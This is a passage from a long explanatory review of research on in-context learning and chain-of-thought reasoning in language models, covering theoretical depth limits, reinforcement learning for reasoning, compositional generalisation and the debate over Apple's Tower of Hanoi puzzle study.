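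The result is less striking than the angles suggest, because about 94% of directions in ten dimensions lie within 120° of a fixed one. The training range therefore left out only about 6% of directions, though the farthest of these, the opposite direction, was 60° from the nearest training task. Goddard and colleagues also found similar transitions with some nonlinear functions. When they varied both the range and the number of training tasks, some networks handled only the tasks they had trained on, some handled new tasks within the training range, and some handled new tasks outside it too.

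In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can learn a general solution that its training doesn't reward because learning is a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but it gets more complicated with every task, while the general solution stays the same size. They tested this on regression, classification, and predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. In the urn task, memorising means assuming that the urn is one of those from training, and the general solution is to count the colours drawn so far. A formula that mixes the two solutions, with only three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

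The formula also explains why the ability to handle new tasks can disappear. With a medium number of tasks, networks first learned the general solution and then, after much more training, switched to memorising. The time before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks, so the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may partly reflect how long they trained their networks.

The type of variety in the training data also matters. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* by Azizian and Hasan (2026) compares training data in which extreme tasks are almost absent with data in which they are fairly common. Making extreme tasks more common helps a model identify an unusual task from its examples, but makes it harder for the model to learn well from limited data.

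### Learning new tasks by similarity

A result from November 2026 changes what these experiments show about pattern matching. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, gave the regression problem to a much simpler method, kernel regression. It makes its predictions with this formula:

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,K(z,z_i)$$

Here *z* is the new prompt, the *z*ᵢ are the prompts in the training data, and *K* is a fixed measure of how similar two prompts are. Training sets only the numbers α. Unlike a transformer, the method has no attention heads and does not develop its own internal representation of the problem.

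As the amount of training data grew, kernel regression first predicted the average training task, regardless of the examples. It then came close to ridge regression and did well on new tasks. The theory predicts a third and final stage, in which it memorises the training tasks and gets worse at new ones. A closely related method reached this stage in practice.

The middle stage occurs because the general solution is simpler to express. With one weight and no noise, multiplying each example's input by its output gives the weight times *x*². The average of *x*² is the same in every task, so the average of these products determines the weight, and multiplying that weight by the new input gives the answer. This solution needs only one kind of product. Telling the training tasks apart needs much more complicated ones, which the method picks up later. According to Turnbull and Simon, the general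 solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one.

The number of training tasks may not be what matters. In three dimensions, a method with fixed internal features handled new tasks almost perfectly after training on just four, because the researchers had chosen four that were evenly spread. When the researchers removed certain statistical irregularities from a set of 256 tasks, transformers trained on it began to memorise much later, or not at all during the experiment. The theory had predicted this, so it seems to apply to transformers too, at least on this problem.

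Kernel regression solves regression tasks that were not in its training data, even though it works by similarity. Critics of language models usually treat answering by similarity to training material as the opposite of learning something new. But a transformer could succeed on such tasks by pattern matching, and a system that matches patterns won't necessarily fail on a new task. Whether it succeeds depends on the measure of similarity and on how far the new task is from the old ones. Turnbull and Simon studied only linear regression with simple inputs, and leave open how their findings would change with natural language. A fixed measure of similarity that works for weighted sums may be no use for legal arguments.

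### Is it learning?

 

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, asked whether full-sized language models learn from the examples in a prompt. In-context learning can meet the usual formal definition of learning, which requires that a system, given enough examples, will probably be approximately correct on new cases from the same source. But meeting that definition doesn't establish how many tasks a model can learn this way, or what happens when the new cases come from a different source.

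De Wynter therefore ran a large experiment. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, it covered four models and nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. A simple task of this general kind is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 0s. Because such tasks have exact rules, a researcher can generate any number of new cases and control how much they differ from the examples.

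In de Wynter's experiments, accuracy rose steadily with more examples, as one would expect if the models were learning the task and not only recognising it. With many examples, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt made little difference.

 

The models relied on regularities in the prompt's examples, so their accuracy fell when new cases did not share those regularities, especially with chain-of-thought prompts. Accuracy also varied considerably between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning that has a limited ability to generalise across all kinds of task.

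The uneven accuracy is a fair objection to any claim that these models had one general method for learning rules. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't find the rules, because tasks that seem similar can require very different amounts of counting, which also caused trouble in the letter-string analogies. The conclusion applies to the models of 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra was working out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games from its own moves, without any solved examples.

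## Chain of thought: what writing out the steps adds

A model can use examples in a prompt to identify the task and sometimes to learn a new rule. Writing out steps helps differently, by letting the model do more computation before it answers. Researchers found in 2022 that written steps help, and the explanation came over the next two years.

### The results of 2022

Wei and colleagues at Google tested five families of models, from 350 million parameters to PaLM's 540 billion. They wrote worked solutions to eight arithmetic problems and put them before the questions in four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on problems of this kind and paired with a second model that picked the most promising answer.

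Chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered immediately. Even the largest models gained little or nothing on problems that need a single operation.

The team also tested which feature of the steps mattered. When a model printed a row of dots instead of steps, it did about as well as with no steps, so longer output alone did not explain the gain. Steps written after the answer didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the worked examples merely helped the model draw on relevant knowledge. Printing only the equation helped on problems with one or two operations, but not much on GSM8K, where finding the equation is much of the work.

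Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made the worked examples unnecessary. The table shows how it changed one InstructGPT model's scores on seven tests besides the two reported earlier. Kojima and colleagues usually tried two ways of asking for the final answer, and the table gives the better percentage for each condition.

| Test | Immediate answer | With "Let's think step by step" |
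|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Saying whether a coin is still heads up after up to four flips | 53.8 | 91.4 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.9 |
| Working out a date | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Solving simple one-equation problems | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions that combine several facts | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 72.6 | 64.6 |

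The largest gains came on tasks where the model had to keep track of something. On common-sense questions, the written reasoning was often sensible, but the model sometimes finished by choosing more than one answer.

Both teams concluded that ordinary prompts had failed to reveal what the models could do. Wei and colleagues said such prompts show only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and left open whether the network was really reasoning. Kojima and colleagues went further and suggested that a simple prompt could bring out broad cognitive abilities rather than skills tied to one task. Their sentence doesn't explain how to solve the problem, and its wording mattered only insofar as it got the model to write out steps. On MultiArith, "First," worked almost as well (77.3%), while "Don't think. Just feel." and "Abrakadabra!" scored 18.8% and 15.5%, close to the 17.7% without an added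 sentence.

This is a good argument that the model could already take each step. But writing out the steps also adds computation, so the argument doesn't show that the model could already solve the whole problem and only needed the right prompt.

### One pass through the network

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, but it can only use results from the layer below. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of work in one pass. A longer question increases the amount of work in each round but not the number of rounds.

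Each forward pass produces one token, which is fed into the first layer on the next pass, so the model can build on it. A row of dots carries no result back to the first layer, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed.

Five cups on a table make the difference clear. Suppose someone swaps the cups in two positions at a time:

```
start              A B C D E
swap 1 and 3       C B A D E
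swap 2 and 5       C E A D B
swap 3 and 4       C E D A B
swap 1 and 5       B E D A C
```

Anyone who writes down every line can work out each one from the line above it and the next swap, so the thousandth line is as easy as the first. A model that answers immediately has to work out the last line from the list of swaps in a fixed number of rounds of computation.

The network can use fewer rounds than there are swaps by combining the swaps in pairs, each pair making a single rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a long enough sequence will need more rounds than a network of fixed depth can perform. For four cups or fewer, mathematicians know methods that need only a fixed number of rounds however many swaps there are. Nobody has found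 such a method for five cups, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The belief about the cups is part of a larger conjecture about two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, using gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input length. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when one combines swaps in pairs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and the conjecture is that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰.

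In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking the order of five items as they are rearranged is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined this with their own results on transformers in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can tell in one pass, for every *n*, whether a sequence of *n* rearrangements puts five items back in their original order. A transformer can do this if it writes out a number of steps proportional to *n*.

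The conjecture was still open in August 2026. Li and colleagues also have a version of their result that does not depend on it, for models that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. In one pass, such a model cannot determine whether a long enough list contains an odd or even number of swaps. This version is certain, but it is weaker evidence about sequential work because the model fails at simple counting.

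*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how many steps transformers need to solve different kinds of problems. The table summarises its results for an input of *n* tokens.

| Written steps | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | At most slightly more; probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
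| About *n* | 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the 120 orders of five cups |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists through the one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | – | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

The positive results from the third row down assume idealised attention, which gives equal weight to some earlier tokens and none to the rest, and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. They also assume that the precision of those numbers can grow slowly with the length of the text. The limits on what a transformer can do do not depend on the idealised attention or the modified rescaling.

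The positive results show that some setting of the parameters would work, but not that training would find it. Li and colleagues prove theirs by constructing a network that computes one gate of a circuit with each token it writes, and the network may differ for each input length. The limits are stronger results because they apply to every setting of the parameters, so training cannot overcome them.

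However, these limits apply as problems grow without bound. Even if each round of combining swaps in pairs takes two layers, a 60-layer network could in principle handle a billion swaps. The theorems therefore don't show that a large model must fail on the short problems in a benchmark.

### How far one pass gets in practice

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items and report where one of the items ended up. Without writing out the steps, most got about 20% right, no better than guessing. They learned the task well when they wrote out the order after each rearrangement.

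The written orders might have helped only by giving these networks more to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to read them back. Most of these networks still did no better than chance. Shallow networks with this extra training did well on moderately long lists in a problem that suits parallel work, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by seven. The extra training alone was therefore not enough for the problem with five items, and the improvement came from reading the results back.

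*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rearrangements of five items a network can track in a single pass. The test used the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks with two layers could track about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Every network tracked more than one rearrangement per layer, so they evidently found some parallel shortcuts, but each reached a limit that longer inputs did not raise.

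Networks that wrote every intermediate order were right every time, even with 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing gives (1.7%). Writing down only some of the intermediate orders didn't help either.

The team then gave the same problem in words to Qwen3 models, open reasoning models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right for four rearrangements and 29% for eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3%. The sequential limit can't explain why a model with dozens of layers fails at four rearrangements, although He and colleagues treat the results as agreement with their theory. Without a chain, the models did equally badly on two similar problems that a single pass can solve in principle. They more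 likely lack practice at answering such questions immediately, so written steps also help large models with problems well within the theoretical limit.

### Connecting facts that training keeps apart

Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman of Stanford proposed another reason in *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023). Training text mostly mentions things together when they are closely related, so a model may learn how A relates to B and how B relates to C without learning how A relates to C.

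Suppose some texts say which town a family comes from, and others say what people in each town do for a living. No text mentions a family and a trade together. Nine tenths of the Moreno family live on the coast and the rest live inland. Nine tenths of people on the coast fish, as do one tenth of those inland, and half of all people fish. If a person's trade depends only on the town, the chance that a Moreno fishes is:

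$$P(\text{fishes}\mid\text{Moreno})=0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

A model that answers immediately has no example linking the family to a trade, so it tends to fall back on the overall figure of 0.5. If it first writes a town and then a trade given that town, it outputs "fishes" 82% of the time, using only connections it has learned.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simple chain of variables. They also trained small transformers on artificial data with about 100 variables, where each training example showed only a cluster of closely related ones. Writing out the intermediate variables made the transformers' estimates much more accurate for pairs that had never appeared together. When the training examples showed all the variables, writing out the steps had no such benefit.

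This explanation does not depend on depth, since a single pass could easily combine two facts if training had prepared the model to do it. Jiao and colleagues think that steps help by splitting a hard problem into familiar ones. They also object that explanations based on depth ignore the model's uncertainty about which task it faces.

On either account, steps let a model answer questions whose parts are familiar but whose combination did not appear in its training text.

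The parts do have to be familiar. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied a one-layer transformer that estimates the hidden weights behind a list of examples and improves its estimate with each written step. In a simplified form, each step multiplies the remaining error for each skill by

$$1-\frac{\text{strength of the skill in the test}}{\text{strength of the skill in training}}$$

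If the two strengths are equal, the error disappears almost at once. If the test relies on a skill four times as heavily as training did, the factor is −3, so the error triples in size with every step and a longer chain makes the answer worse. The model is greatly simplified, but the researchers saw similar effects in a network with GPT-2's architecture.

### Where the gain appears

*To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a 2024 paper by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, collects results from more than 100 other papers. Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as manipulating strings of letters, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

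The team also ran its own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. One of these, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Up to 95% of the total gain from chain of thought on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The researchers also separated making a plan from carrying it out, and found that most of the benefit came from carrying it out. Ordinary software executed the same plans better than the models did.

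This fits the sequential explanation well, because mathematics and symbolic tasks have many steps that depend on one another, while the answer to a question about law may depend on one fact. But averages can hide exceptions. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM with written steps was 95.4% accurate at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence about open-ended work, such as planning a project, where a model may need to revise its ideas.

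Writing out steps can also make models perform worse. Ryan Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that it did so on some tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation hurts people. In one task, models studied example strings of letters, then judged whether other strings followed the same hidden grammar. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36 points lower on this task than GPT-4o did when answering immediately.

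He and colleagues measured how much later reasoning models depend on their chain of thought. They let four open models finish reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler, and then forced an answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 82 points. Without the chain, the largest model still solved a third of MATH-500 and the smallest solved 13%, but accuracy fell by a similar amount at every size. The larger models solved more problems in one pass, and also more of the problems that needed steps.

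These figures may exaggerate how much the models depend on written steps, because developers train reasoning models to think before answering, not to respond to a page of filler. The figures also don't measure how many of the problems no model could solve in a single pass, because nobody knows that theoretical limit for a mathematics competition.

### From a prompt to a training method

Prompting a model for steps makes it imitate the worked solutions in its training text. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford instead had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, then trained it on its own solutions that ended in the right answer.

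Reinforcement learning turns this into a continuous process. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program marks each final answer 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each mark *r* with the marks of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It does not grade individual steps. Steps such as checking a result or starting again become more common if the attempts that include them succeed more often.

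When all eight attempts fail, they get the same mark, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Each update can therefore only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. But the model changes during training, so a chain it would almost never have written at the start can become likely after thousands of updates.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether reasoning models can solve problems that their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, cannot. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it is:

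$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%, while the trained model solves the easy one in 90% and never solves the hard one. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, but the trained model still solves only the easy one.

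Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not expanded the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's chains of thought did expand that range.

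Critics objected that a base model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and checked chains for some of the hardest problems by hand, finding valid solutions for most. Xumeng Wen and colleagues at Microsoft replied with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. Another language model graded the attempts and may have made mistakes, but luck clearly accounts for some of the base models' success.

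Success at large values of *k* is also a flawed measure of ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts any model could produce any proof. A student who finds the answer once in 1,000 tries, and can't tell which try was right, doesn't know how to solve the problem in the usual sense. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is based on expected reward, so under it an increase in success rate from 2% to 90% is a large gain, even if the model could already solve the same problems with enough attempts.

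Some results strongly support the view that training draws out what is already in the model. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from the model itself. But Llama models did not show the same effect, and Qwen's gain may be partly due to having seen the test questions in training. In another 2025 study, the same model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and completed more than half of the questions word for word.

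Other results show that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new kinds of problems. Researchers at Nvidia used it to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems, after which the model could solve some types of puzzle that it had previously failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so it was not strictly a base model, but the new successes came from the reinforcement learning.

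Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported an experiment in December 2025 that helps reconcile these findings. They pretrained their own models on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from. Reinforcement learning improved scores at 128 attempts only when its problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. The models learned nothing new from problems they could already solve, and they had no successes to learn from when the problems were much too hard. If this holds for large models, Yang Yue and colleagues' results reflect the training runs they studied rather than a general limit on reinforcement learning.

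In September 2026, He and colleagues tested whether this training removes the need for written steps and found that it doesn't. After reinforcement learning, their small networks got 71% to 80% of 32-step problems right with the chain and fell to chance without it. Qwen3 models trained with either correct or random marks also lost most of their accuracy on MATH-500 when the team erased their chains. These results don't settle whether the training adds ability or draws out existing ability, since the trained model could rely on the chain in either case.

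### What a prompt can show about a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, so comparing prompts with and without a request for steps no longer shows what the steps contribute. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania made this comparison in 2025 on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 25 times. Asking the models to think step by step raised the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about three points and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about three. The answers took 20% to 80% longer.

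A zero-shot success by a reasoning model is also weaker evidence about what pretraining alone produces. Kojima and colleagues could argue that InstructGPT was not built specifically for multi-step reasoning. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding them for it, so a reasoning model's success may come more from practice on similar problems than from the varied text that Bubeck credited.

Failures have also become harder to interpret. GPT-4 failed Bubeck's puzzle about changing one digit when it had to name the digit before doing the sums, and many of the weaknesses McCoy and colleagues found appeared when models answered immediately. Such tests measure what a model can do in one or a few passes. To learn more about where an ability comes from, researchers need to test both the base model and the finished one, with enough attempts from each to distinguish rare success from none. Open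 models such as Olmo 3 make this possible, but outsiders can test only the finished version of most commercial reasoning models.

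## How far step-by-step reasoning reaches beyond training

A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to combine known steps in new ways and produce longer solutions than any it was trained on. These abilities help distinguish reasoning from pattern matching, and a model is most likely to show them when it writes out its steps. Researchers have tested new combinations mostly on small artificial tasks, where they control the training data. They have tested longer solutions mostly on old puzzles, where a program can check every move.

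### Known steps in new combinations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch to transform strings of letters. The main experiments used two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gave a string and two operations, and the worked examples showed the string after the first operation and then the answer:

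```
problem              written step       answer
A P P L [F1] [F2]    N C C Y [F2]       C C Y N
```

Two operations make four ordered pairs. The models solved every problem when tested on pairs they had trained on, but 0.01% of problems when they trained on three pairs and were tested on the fourth.

In their written steps, models that were never trained on F1 followed by F1 always got the first operation right, then almost always gave a wrong answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, they were copying the most similar pair in their training data, F1 followed by F2. For APPL, that gives CCYN, but the right answer is APPL, because two shifts of 13 letters return each letter to itself.

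The opposite mismatch appeared when models trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F2 followed by F1. All their answers were right, but all their written steps were wrong. The order of these two operations does not affect the result, so the models could apply them in the familiar order and still get the right string. When the researchers paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order did matter, accuracy on the swapped order was zero.

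Small changes in length did as much damage. Models trained on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter problems right, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

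*R* is the average loss, a measure of error, and *B* is the largest loss possible. Δ runs from 0, when training and test problems have the same distribution, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The last term shrinks as the number of training examples *n* grows, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The theorem guarantees good performance when Δ is small but does not predict bad performance when Δ is large. For a pair that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem only limits the loss to about 2*B*, which adds no information because the loss can't exceed *B*. The evidence for brittleness therefore comes entirely from the experiments.

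Much of the lost accuracy returned quickly when a further round of training included the missing combination at just 0.015% of the data, or three examples in 20,000. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that models need similar patterns in their training. But so few examples could hardly teach a network to shift every letter of any string. It probably could do that already and only had to learn that F1 can follow F1. In the three pairs of operations used in the original training, only F2 followed F1, so the network could ignore the second label whenever the first was F1. Li and Webb's small networks took a similar shortcut when their training had little variety.

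The implications for large models trained on varied text are less clear. Zhao and colleagues gave two pretrained models the same training, and on the new combination Llama 3 8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. Pretraining on trillions of tokens evidently didn't prevent the failure. But after training on problems with two operations, both models also got 0% on problems with only one, which is odd because they had just performed two operations perfectly. This suggests that the extra training had made them answer in one fixed format.

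The labels F1 and F2 also meant nothing to these models before that training. The experiment therefore shows how a pretrained model generalizes from narrow new training, but gives little evidence of how it combines operations it has seen in thousands of contexts, such as adding and multiplying. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a question is from those models' training data.

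### When the steps do recombine

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reached almost the opposite result in November 2026. They treat a chain of thought as one predictor that the model applies again and again, each time reading the current state of the problem and writing the next step. The training data contains examples of single steps but no complete solutions. Under these assumptions they prove that:

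$$R_{\text{task}}\;\le\;\frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the average loss on step *i*, *T* is the number of steps, *k* is the number of tokens in each step, and *B* is again the largest possible loss. The theorem holds because a chain with no mistakes so far is in a correct state, so its first mistake has to be an ordinary mistake on a single step. If each of nine steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the whole chain goes wrong at most 9% of the time, even if nobody has combined those steps before.

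This requires each step to resemble the steps in training, and the text the model reads to contain everything the next step needs. The bound gets weaker with each step that differs from those in training. Liang and colleagues also show that the part of the bound due to limited data grows only with the square root of *T*, because one network learns from the data for all the steps.

To test the theory, they trained the open model Qwen3-4B to apply five operations, such as reversing, rotating and duplicating, to sequences of six symbols. The table shows its percentage accuracy on longer problems, with and without written steps. The three training sets contained a similar number of steps in total.

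| Training problems | Written steps? | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 1 operation | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 or 5 operations | Yes | 100 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 or 5 operations | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

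A model trained only on single operations could chain three of them correctly 91.8% of the time when it wrote out the steps. In another test, the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, so it appeared only in single-step ones. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was left out. For reversal, accuracy was 87% with written steps and 5.5% without them.

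The model had more trouble with longer problems than with combining steps. It solved 91.8% of the three-step problems, which implies about 97.2% accuracy per step. At that rate it should have solved 77% of the nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. Each step must have become less reliable as the problems grew, perhaps partly because duplicating symbols produces longer sequences than the model had practised on. Even a little practice with multi-step chains made this decline much smaller.

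Accuracy also depends on what the model writes at each step. Each written step normally included the current sequence and a list of the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed some of this information, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

Model size can't explain the failure in the letter-string experiments, since Qwen3-14B failed there and the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded here. The difference may be that Qwen3-4B was trained on single operations or a wide mixture of them, while the other models were trained only on pairs and could respond to the whole pair instead of the current step. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative, but it agrees with the earlier experiments in which more varied training led networks to general solutions.

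Large commercial models have trained on an enormous variety of combinations, so they should be closer to the conditions in which recombination works. But Liang and colleagues' theory does not cover reinforcement learning, which is how most reasoning models learned to write long chains of reasoning.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about length involves a nineteenth-century puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, one has to move all the others to the middle peg, then move the largest, then move the others on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then:

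$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves to solve with three disks, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and more than a million with twenty. The method stays the same as disks are added, so the puzzle tests whether a system can keep following that method.

Researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others in Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They had become wary of mathematics benchmarks. People did better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, which suggests that some of the 2024 questions were in the training data. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty gradually. The other three were:

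- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row must swap sides in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves;
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too;
- Blocks World, in which the player rebuilds stacks of blocks in a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move.

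On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Claude's chains of thought often contained the solution early and then continued with wrong alternatives. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly better. Their correct solutions tended to appear late in the chain, after several failed attempts. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model dropped to zero.

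The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning models. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus treated generalising beyond the training data as still the core problem for neural networks, though he granted that they do it somewhat better than in 1998.

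### Objections and replies

Some of the most widely repeated objections came from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors and found its popularity "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later statement in which the comment's author calls it "obvious satire" that readers had mistaken for serious work, but also says it identified real problems with the Apple paper. The comment's arguments have to be judged on their merits, and one of them was certainly right.

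That argument concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had set such puzzles and scored the models' answers as failures. Their revised paper leaves these cases out because the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, an explanation that understates the problem. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

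This reply holds for the models they tested but not for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases. It had little trouble with two-person boats, and it reliably solved the case of 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which needs nearly 200 moves. That case is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, which has few solutions and no such routine, so Gemini had more difficulty finding a plan than carrying out a long one.

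Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi failures came from limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for up to around 12 disks, and one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that the collapse began at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before they ran out of space, and suggested that they had cut their answers short. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

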